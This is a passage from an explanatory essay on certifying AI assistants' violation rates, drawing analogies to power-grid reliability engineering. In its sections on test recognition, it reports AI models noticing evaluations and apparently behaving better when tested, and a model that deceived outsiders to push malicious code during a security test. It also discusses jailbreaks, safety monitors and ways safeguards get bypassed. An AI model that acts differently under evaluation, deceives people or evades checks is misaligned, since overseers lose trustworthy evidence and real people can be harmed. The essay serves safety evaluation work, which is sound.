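| Jones and colleagues | Estimate, extrapolated to more prompts | A population of prompts |
| Angell and colleagues | Estimate | One prompt, with an extension to a population |
| Nazeri and colleagues, tree search | Proved lower bound | One prompt |

Importance sampling can give an upper bound on the violation probability if the tester can prove that no failure has a weight above some maximum. In the example with 900 draws, 90 of them failures, the failure rate under the altered distribution is at most about 12% with 95% confidence. If no failure has a weight above 10⁻⁵, the true violation probability is at most about 1.2 in a million, with the same confidence.

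The maximum weight must also hold for failures the tester has never seen. Lukashevich and colleagues can prove a maximum because they know the distribution of the errors and the equation for every limit. For a language model, the tester would have to show that the unsafe version is much more likely than the original to write each possible harmful answer, including kinds nobody has thought of. A tester can guarantee a maximum by drawing some answers from the original model. If half the answers come from it, no weight can exceed 2. But showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would then require about six million draws without a failure, twice as many as ordinary testing.

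## When test results mislead

A developer can test an assistant on three million prompts, find no violations, calculate the binomial bound correctly and still certify an unsafe assistant. The judge may have missed the violations, or the prompts may have been too similar to count as separate tests. Attackers may send prompts that a random draw would almost never produce, and a model may behave better when it detects a test than it does in use.

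### Errors by the judge

If a meter measures the flow on a power line to within 1 MW, the operator can enforce a 100 MW limit by keeping the reading at or below 99 MW. No instrument measures harm, so the developer of an AI assistant has to rely on a judge. When violations are rare, the judge's mistakes can far outnumber the violations.

Suppose 0.01% of answers are violations, and the judge flags 90% of violations but also 1% of harmless answers. In a million answers, the judge flags 90 of the 100 violations and 9,999 harmless answers. The reported violation rate is 1.01%, about a hundred times the true rate, and 99% of the flags are false.

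Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. If F is the share of answers that the judge flags, s its catch rate (the share of violations it flags) and a its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless answers it flags), the violation probability is

V = (F − a) / (s − a).

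In the example, this gives (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which is 0.01%.

The developer has to estimate s and a by comparing the judge's labels with people's, and this adds uncertainty. If the judge labels n test answers, and the comparison uses m₀ harmless answers and m₁ violations, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − V)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + V² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − a)².

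*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the variance grows quickly as the judge gets weaker. Halving the gap between s and a quadruples the variance, other things being equal.

With a large n, nearly all the uncertainty in the example comes from the false-alarm rate. Even if people label 10,000 harmless answers, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, eleven times the violation rate. The estimate can also be negative, as happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalog. For one catalog, an error rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

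Estimating the 0.01% rate to within about 10% this way would take about 125 million human labels, while people could reach the same accuracy without a judge by labeling a million answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, derive a condition for when a judge improves on human labels alone. If the violation rate and the limit are both 0.01% and the judge catches 90% of violations, its false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.007%, which means it would have to raise fewer false alarms than there are violations.

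Judges are more useful when the limit is looser. Suppose the limit is 5%, people label 1,000 answers, and the same judge labels another 10,000. At a violation rate of exactly 5%, the judge would flag 5.45% of answers. Feng and colleagues subtract a margin for the uncertainty in all three estimates, so the assistant passes if the judge flags fewer than about 4.7%. An assistant with a true rate of 3.5% would pass about 90% of the time, compared with about 75% using the human labels alone. The 95% confidence is approximate, and Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may be less accurate when failures are rare.

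### Measured error rates

Safety judges make many more errors than the judge in the example, at least on difficult material. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on about 35,000 answers to Chinese prompts designed to provoke harmful content. Several language models labeled the answers, and three experts checked samples of the labels.

| Judge | Violations caught | Harmless answers flagged |
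|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45.4% | 6.8% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% |

Qwen3Guard can also label an answer as disputed. Counting those answers as violations raises its catch rate to 60.2% and its false-alarm rate to 14.9%. PolyGuard flagged harmless answers more often than harmful ones, so on these prompts a PolyGuard flag was evidence that the answer was safe. The false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because even the harmless answers here were replies to risky prompts.

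Test results also depend on the type of judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges on 596 answers that people had labeled. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, while three small general-purpose models caught 6%, 17% and 65%. The classifier's other reported figures imply that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognize explicit harm such as violence better than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance.

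The correction formula still works if violations become more or less common, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that several rival methods don't. But the error rates often change too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked one judge against human labels on the same tasks, with and without giving the assistant a memory of earlier work. The judge flagged 35 of 772 harmless answers (5%) without the memory and 112 of 678 (17%) with it. A developer who used the error rates measured without memory to correct the results with memory would estimate a violation rate of 32%, compared with 21% based on the human labels.

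Human labels are uncertain too. *Chain of Risk* (2026) checked 80 examples and found that people's harm scores agreed slightly less with each other than with the scores of two language-model judges.

### Reviewing the flags

When violations are rare, people can review every answer the judge flags. In the example with a million answers, they would read 10,089 flagged answers and find 90 violations. Dividing by the catch rate of 90% gives an estimate of 100, accurate to within about 10%. This takes about a hundredth of the labels people would need without a judge. False alarms take up reviewers' time but no longer distort the estimate.

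The developer still has to know the catch rate. A thousand known violations are enough to estimate it to within about two percentage points, but only if they resemble the violations that occur in real answers. A developer who collects them from answers the judge has flagged will get a catch rate close to 100%, however many violations the judge misses. Checking a random sample of unflagged answers avoids this problem. But if people read 10,000 of them and find no violations, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.03% of unflagged answers are violations, and that limit is three times the rate they are trying to measure.

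*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a two-stage search for cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search found four incidents. A narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three, because it left out a set of transcripts that included the fourth. Even a careful review in the second stage cannot find a case that the first stage missed. For a similar reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes the rates of cheating that its monitor detects as lower bounds.

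### Tests that fail together

A single cause can make backup systems fail together, as happened with the DC-10's three hydraulic systems. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and often allow for it by assuming that a fixed share of failures, the beta factor, affects every backup at once. If two pumps each fail to start 1% of the time and the beta factor is 5%, both will fail together about 0.06% of the time, six times as often as if their failures were independent.

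Test prompts can share causes of failure too. Developers often produce them from templates, which are fixed patterns that a program fills in with different topics or names. If an assistant handles one prompt from a template safely, it will probably handle the others safely as well. Statisticians measure this similarity with the correlation ρ between results from the same template. A value of 0 means that the results are unrelated, and 1 means that they are always the same. For N prompts with m from each template, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate is

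N / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ ).

With a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 prompts from 100 templates are equivalent to about 198 independent prompts (10,000/50.5). If the test finds no violations, a developer who treats all 10,000 as independent will claim with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 0.03%. The bound for 198 independent prompts is 1.5%, about fifty times higher.

Writing more prompts from the same templates hardly helps. A thousand prompts per template, or 100,000 in all, would be worth about 200 independent ones. With 5,000 templates and two prompts from each, the same total of 10,000 prompts would be worth about 6,700 independent ones. The templates must also be a random sample of what users ask, which a safety team's own list seldom is.

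The developer usually doesn't know ρ and can't estimate it from a test without violations. The safest approach is to count each template as a single test, so that 100 templates without a violation support a limit of about 3%. If there are violations, the developer can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole templates at random from the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to study how similar different reviews of the same scientific paper were. It redrew whole papers 10,000 times and varied the judge's error rates each time, so its intervals accounted for both the correlation within papers and the judge's errors. The method fails when there are no violations, because every redrawn sample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero.

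Copies of a model also fail together. If a thousand human advisers each have a 1% chance of holding some dangerous misconception, about ten of them will usually hold it. If a model has a 1% chance of the same flaw, either all thousand copies have it or none do. The expected number is ten in both cases, but there is a 1% chance that all the copies are wrong at once. Testing more copies of the model therefore gives no information about whether another model, or the next version, would share the flaw.

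Several judges can also share a flaw and miss the same violations. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 answers to harmful requests, many of which had been modified to get past the model's safeguards. The judges were right only slightly more often than chance. However, the sample included only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so it left out the easy cases in which a model plainly refuses.

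The four judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and were still wrong. Three of them were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. If the errors had been independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same. A second judge from another company may therefore add much less than its own error rates suggest, and its agreement with the first can't replace human review.

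### Attackers choose the prompt

Suppose a grid has 100 lines, and losing one critical line would black out a city. A storm that brings down one line at random has a 1% chance of causing the blackout, but a saboteur who has studied the grid will choose the critical line.

Grid planners therefore treat deliberate attacks differently from the weather. In 2013, attackers with rifles damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California. NERC's subsequent standard, CIP-014, requires owners to identify the substations whose loss could make the grid unstable or start a cascade, have an outside party verify the list, and plan how to protect them. It sets no limit on the probability of an attack. Researchers also use interdiction models, in which a hypothetical attacker can disable a fixed number of components and picks the most damaging combination. The operator then limits the damage as much as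 possible. On the Pacific Northwest grid, an attacker who can disable two lines has about 4.1 million pairs to choose from. A computer can search that many pairs, but the possible prompts to an AI model are too numerous to list.

When an assistant is under attack, the relevant quantity is closer to the maximum of the elicitation probability p(q) than to its average over users' prompts. If one prompt in a million always produces a harmful answer and the rest never do, someone trying prompts at random would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of finding a bad one. An attacker who learns from each refusal and finds bad prompts a thousand times as efficiently would need only about 693 for the same chance. The attacker can then publish the prompt for people with no skill to use. Reweighting test results for gradual drift in the traffic can't correct for this, since the new prompts spread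 because they work.

When Yang and colleagues sent plain but risky prompts to four models, between 0.9% and 3.4% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model. With prompts modified to hide their purpose, the range was 12% to 30%. The two sets of prompts differed in other ways too, so the modifications may not account for the whole increase.

Limiting the maximum is seldom practical, since for most assistants some prompt probably exists that would produce a harmful answer, and certified robustness covers only defined sets of edits. It is more workable to limit what attackers can achieve with a given number of attempts or amount of effort. A limit on the success rate per attempt is incomplete without the number of attempts, since a 0.1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over a thousand independent attempts.

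A limit on effort might require that a skilled team have at most a 10% chance of finding a general way around the safeguards in 100 hours. This is again a chance constraint, but each scenario is a team rather than a prompt. Under the binomial bound, 29 independent teams must all fail to show with 95% confidence that the limit holds. That takes 2,900 hours of work. A 1% limit would require 299 teams. The teams must also be as capable as the attackers the developer is worried about, and they must work independently. If they all learned the same techniques from the same papers, their failures may provide only as much evidence as those of a few independent teams.

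AISI has measured effort in this way, though without such a limit. The time its testers needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable. A few hours of work will deter a casual user but not a determined group. The required time can also fall suddenly when someone invents or publishes a better method, so an old measurement may be too optimistic even if the model hasn't changed.

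### Models that recognize tests

Unlike a power line, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, because test prompts may look artificial. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The result also matters for the public assistant Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

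A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic tried to measure how often this awareness changed behavior by examining the model's internal states during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures from the company's safety documentation for the model and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had listed among its limitations that awareness of tests might be more common than the company believed.

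The effect on a certificate could be large. Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 1% of real requests, suspects a test in 96% of test cases, and never gives a harmful answer when it suspects one. A test of 10,000 prompts would find about four violations. Using the binomial bound, the developer would certify with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 0.1%, although the true rate is 1%. If the developer could pick out the 400 prompts that raised no suspicion, the four violations among them would give the correct rate. But a model doesn't always write down its suspicions, and the prompts that raise none may be unusual in other ways.

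A better result from a newer model is therefore hard to interpret. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project by deceiving people outside the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in later experiments, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested.

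A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can also lead to harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model thinks the situation is simulated. Good behavior, however, is weak evidence of safety when the model recognizes the test.

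Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known engineering case of misleading test results. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen installed software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it recognized these conditions. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Longer laboratory tests would only have produced more clean results. Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and the EU later added road tests to its approval process. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to recognize the test, but a language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

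### Tests drawn from real use

The nearest equivalent of a road test is to give the new model prompts from real conversations, with personal details removed. These prompts don't look artificial, as many written tests do, and they come in the same proportions as users' requests. An assistant with a billion requests a year receives about 2.7 million a day, so a little over one day's traffic is enough to test a limit of one violation in a million, if no violations occur and the judge is reliable. The developer can check whether the model recognizes the tests by asking it to sort a mixture of tests and real conversations. If it does no better than chance, recognition is less likely to be distorting the results, although a model that can recognize tests might hide this ability.

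Replaying recorded prompts works less well for long conversations. After the new model's first answer, the user's next recorded message may no longer make sense, so another model has to play the user. The problem is worse for an agent that sends emails or changes files, because the developer can't let an untested model act on real accounts and must simulate the results. Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal the test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). More realistic simulations help, but a more capable model may notice smaller flaws in them.

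Real conversations also contain few of the most dangerous requests and none of the attacks that people will invent after the release. A developer who adds such requests has to write them or have a model write them, which brings back artificial prompts that the tested model may recognize. Ordinary traffic can therefore support a certificate for ordinary use, but the developer needs a separate test for attackers, with its own limit.

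## Staying within the limit in operation

A grid operator can accept a 1% chance that a line overloads or reserves run short because other measures then take over, though each of these can also fail. Bialek (2019) says in a presentation on a British power cut, "You can NEVER prevent blackouts happening but you can reduce their probability". A violation limit that is safe with these measures may be much too loose without them.

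### A generator loss in Britain

When a power plant fails, the frequency falls, and reserves add power within seconds. Operators then redispatch over several minutes, ordering some generators to produce more and others less. Relays, which are automatic protective switches, disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. If the frequency keeps falling, other relays cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, which is called load shedding.

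Britain needed all of these on August 9, 2019. The operator held 1,000 MW of fast reserves, enough to replace the largest single source on the grid at the time. At 16:52:33, lightning struck a line north of London. The table follows the timeline in National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

| Time after the strike | Event | Total generation lost |
|---|---|---|
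| 0.07 seconds | Relays disconnect the line, which returns to service 20 seconds later | |
| About 1 second | An offshore wind farm, a steam turbine and many small generators drop out | 1,481 MW |
| 10 seconds | Reserves are supplying at least 650 MW | |
| 25 seconds | The frequency stops falling at 49.1 Hz | |
| 58 seconds | A gas turbine trips, with all reserves already in use | 1,691 MW |
| 76 seconds | The frequency reaches 48.8 Hz and relays cut off 931 MW of demand | |
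| 85 seconds | A second gas turbine trips | 1,878 MW |
| Under 5 minutes | The frequency is back at 50 Hz, after operators order another 1,240 MW | |
| 45 minutes | All customers have power again | |

Load shedding cut off 1.1 million customers, or 3.2% of demand, for at most 45 minutes, so they went without at most about 700 megawatt-hours. A ten-hour national blackout would have left customers without about 290,000 megawatt-hours, some 400 times as much. Even so, about 60 trains shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and half of them needed a visit from a technician before they could restart. The relays also cut off Newcastle airport.

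The wind farm and the steam turbine together lost 981 MW, just within the reserve. Protective relays caused the other 500 MW of losses by disconnecting small generators, as they do when the frequency or timing of the current changes suddenly. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) simulated the event and found that either better reserves or up-to-date relay settings on the small generators could have avoided the load shedding.

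### Layers around an assistant

An assistant's developer can also add layers of protection. An output classifier works like a relay, blocking a harmful answer before the user sees it. Abstention resembles load shedding, since the assistant refuses some harmless requests to avoid answering a dangerous one. An agent can wait for a person to approve risky actions. If 0.1% of a billion requests a year need approval and each takes two minutes, the developer needs about a dozen reviewers working every day.

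Limited permissions cap the size of a loss. An agent that can spend at most $50 without approval can still make a bad purchase, but not a ruinous one. In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users first. A version that gives a harmful answer to one request in 10,000 would produce about three harmful answers a day with 1% of the traffic, instead of 270 with all of it. However, collecting the three million answers needed to test a limit of one in a million would take 110 days at that share. As a last resort, the developer can withdraw the model.

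Anthropic has published error rates for one such layer, a pair of classifiers that screen prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 synthetic prompts. On real traffic, they raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. For the assistant with a billion requests a year, that would mean 3.8 million more refusals. If one request in 10,000 were a jailbreak attempt, 4,400 attempts would still succeed, more than four times the 1,000 allowed by a limit of one in a million.

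These layers have less time to act than the grid's. A line takes minutes to overheat, but a user can copy an answer as soon as it appears. Nobody can make a reader forget instructions for a weapon or someone's private medical details, and a correction may never reach the people who saw a false accusation. Advice that a user has already acted on may also do permanent damage. Withdrawing a model stops further answers unless the developer has published its weights, since other people can then keep running their copies. A developer can reverse or delay some actions, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup or holding a payment for a day before sending it. For text, almost all the protection has to work before the user sees the answer, and a classifier that checks an answer while the user is reading it may stop it too late.

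### When layers fail together

Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful answers together miss 0.01% if their errors are independent, but still miss 1% if they miss the same answers. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) likewise multiply the failure rates of redundant parts only when the failures are independent.

As with backup pumps, even a small overlap in failures matters. If 0.5% of harmful answers are in a code that neither filter can read, the two filters together miss at least 0.5% of harmful answers, fifty times the 0.01% they would miss if they failed independently. An attacker who learns the code gets past both filters every time. The developer should therefore measure the second filter's miss rate on answers that the first has missed.

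The British power cut also raises the question of whether failures are independent. National Grid ESO describes the losses at the wind farm and the gas-fired plant as independent, though both coincided with the lightning. The UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* examines whether they were connected. If each plant dropped out at random once a year, both would do so within a second of each other about once in 16 million years. The plants had different faults. The wind turbines' control software reacted badly to the voltage disturbance, and three speed sensors on the gas-fired plant's steam turbine disagreed. But the timing strongly suggests that one lightning strike exposed both faults, so multiplying the plants' separate failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing both at once.

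### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to make AI safety more like control engineering. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

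For a grid controller, the world model would contain the power flow equations and a set of possible wind outcomes. The specification could be a chance constraint on overloads. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier checks the effects of its outputs.

Such a proof depends on the accuracy of the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in it. If the model has at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least 0.9999ⁿ. For a controller that acts every fifteen minutes, this bound is 99% over a day but only 3% over a year. A short guarantee that the system keeps renewing is therefore much easier to trust than a long one.

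The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a program to develop the approach. The program's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), gives an example of a specification in which the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 10⁻⁴. This is a chance constraint with a comparison added to exclude harm that would have happened anyway.

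One design in the plan puts the verifier into the control loop, with a simple backup controller:

1. The AI controller proposes an action.
2. The verifier checks whether the backup controller could still bring the system to safety after that action.
3. If so, the action goes ahead.
4. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup controller takes over. The previous check has already shown that it can recover.

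Suppose the 100 MW line is carrying 88 MW, the wind can add up to 5 MW per step, and the backup controller can cut 8 MW per step. If the AI controller proposes to add 5 MW, the flow could reach 98 MW, and the backup could still bring it down even in the worst wind. If it proposes to add 10 MW, the flow could reach 103 MW, so the backup takes over.

### ARIA's program and the grid

Dalrymple planned to demonstrate the method in at least one narrow domain, and balancing electricity grids was one candidate. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced a project to give operators enough confidence to use AI agents to balance the grid. PSAL Oxford, the lab running the project, says on its page *ARIA SAGEflex* that Britain will need to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, too many for one central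 computer to schedule. Agents trained by reinforcement learning could coordinate them, but the lack of safety guarantees keeps operators from using these agents. In 2026 the lab published a method for training large numbers of them to respect network limits. It also showed that AI data centers could help steady the grid's frequency by capping their processors' power.

ARIA has since changed direction. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so paying a team to build specialized ones no longer seemed worthwhile. In the updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, who now directs the program, moves the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann adds that international agreement to release powerful AI only behind such verifiers has become less likely.

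The program now concentrates on cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects in that area with £22 million in funding. In its *Safeguarded AI TA3 call for proposal* (2024), ARIA had planned £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and £8.4 million for a second. It has dropped the second phase for physical systems, though the first-phase projects will finish and a few may get extensions. Grid balancing remains on ARIA's list of possible uses, but the program ends in 2027, and a trial of the full method on a working grid before then looks unlikely.

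### Bounding the risk of each action

A verifier needs a world model, but several may fit the data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose keeping many theories of the world and judging each action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% given the data, and under them the chance that an action causes harm is 0.01%, 0.1% and 20%, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.2%, so a filter with a 1% limit would allow the action, which is a serious mistake if the third theory is true. The method ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. At α = 5%, it drops the third theory and the bound is 0.1%. At α = 0.5%, it keeps the third theory,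 the bound is 20%, and the filter blocks the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at every step with confidence 1 − β, provided that α is below β times the system's prior probability for the true theory. Unlike the scenario approach, this doesn't require the data to be independent draws. But the true theory must be on the list, and α may have to be very small. If the true theory's prior probability is one in a million, 95% confidence requires α to be below 1 in 20 million, which could let very improbable theories block almost any action.

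The experiment shows this trade-off on a small scale. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. There were 1,024 theories, all equally likely at first, so 95% confidence would require α to be below about 0.005%. The filter rejected almost every action when α was near zero, and the agent rarely died but earned little, while with α near 1 it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the method did about as well as the simple average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

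The calculation would be far harder for a language model. A neural network would have to estimate the probabilities of the theories, and Bengio and colleagues list the network's errors among the open problems because an agent might learn to exploit them.

### Can anyone build the world model?

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can build adequate world models for the most serious AI risks. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would mean simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The effects of a chatbot's answer are even harder to model, because the user might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to anyone in the world, so the modeler wouldn't know whose mind to simulate. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*,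 Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof if the prediction is true. Ammann also points to existing narrow uses in aviation and rail. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

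This reply works well for a grid, where a proof that covers the full range of a wind farm's output is still useful, but poorly for a chatbot. A model that covered everything a reader might do with an answer would include harmful uses of nearly every useful answer, so the verifier would reject nearly all useful answers. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves use "harmful" advice from a chatbot as an example of something hard to specify.

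Proofs may be more useful where an answer leads to a physical action. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine would block one route from a dangerous answer to a weapon without anyone having to model the conversation.

### Watching for a rising rate

A certificate describes the assistant at the time of the test, so the developer has to keep checking that it still applies. Factories do this with control charts, which plot a count over time and raise an alarm when it goes above a set level. At exactly one violation per million requests, the assistant with a billion requests a year would average 2.7 violations a day. The usual alarm level is three standard deviations above the average, which here means eight or more violations in a day. False alarms would occur about once in 140 days. If the violation rate doubled,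 the chart would take about five days on average to raise an alarm.

A cumulative sum chart can catch a small, lasting increase sooner. Each day the developer subtracts four, a value between the normal average and the doubled one, from the number of violations and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero if it goes negative. With an alarm level of eight, counts of 6, 7, 5 and 6 give totals of 2, 5, 6 and 8. The alarm goes off on the fourth day, although no single day had eight violations. The developer could also use a sequential test like the betting test, betting that the rate is too high.

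Both charts depend on a judge to find violations, so a change in the judge's error rates can look like a change in the assistant's behavior.

Some changes should call for a new test even if no alarm has gone off. New weights, instructions or filters make a different assistant, and new tools can add kinds of violation that the old test didn't cover. New users change the mix of prompts. The British wind farm shows how a change in conditions can undermine earlier evidence. A transformer and an offshore circuit were out of service that day, which weakened the farm's internal network and contributed to the failure. The owner later changed the network's configuration and updated the turbines' software.

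Retesting is affordable if an automatic judge is good enough. At a tenth of a cent per answer, a test of three million answers costs $3,000. A developer who updates the assistant every week and wants 95% confidence in all 52 certificates together needs about seven million answers without a violation each week, which costs about $360,000 a year.

### Reporting incidents

Three days after the British power cut, the energy regulator Ofgem asked National Grid ESO for an interim report by the end of that week and a full one by September 6, four weeks after the cut. The published report includes a timeline accurate to milliseconds and technical reports from the owners of the failed plants. An outside engineering firm, DNV GL, checked the analysis. National Grid ESO recommended reviewing the settings on trains, the list of sites exposed to load shedding, and whether the grid should hold larger reserves.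 Other companies could use these findings to fix the same weaknesses in their own equipment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable AI models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The New York deadline is shorter than the week National Grid ESO had for its interim report, but a first notice contains much less than an investigation. An SB 53 report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require a technical analysis of the cause, and it exempts the reports from public records requests.

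SB 53 also covers only serious events, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A developer whose assistant began giving harmful answers at ten times its certified rate would have to report it only if the consequences were that serious. The British report, by contrast, covered a power cut of at most 45 minutes, because the same weaknesses could have caused a much larger one.
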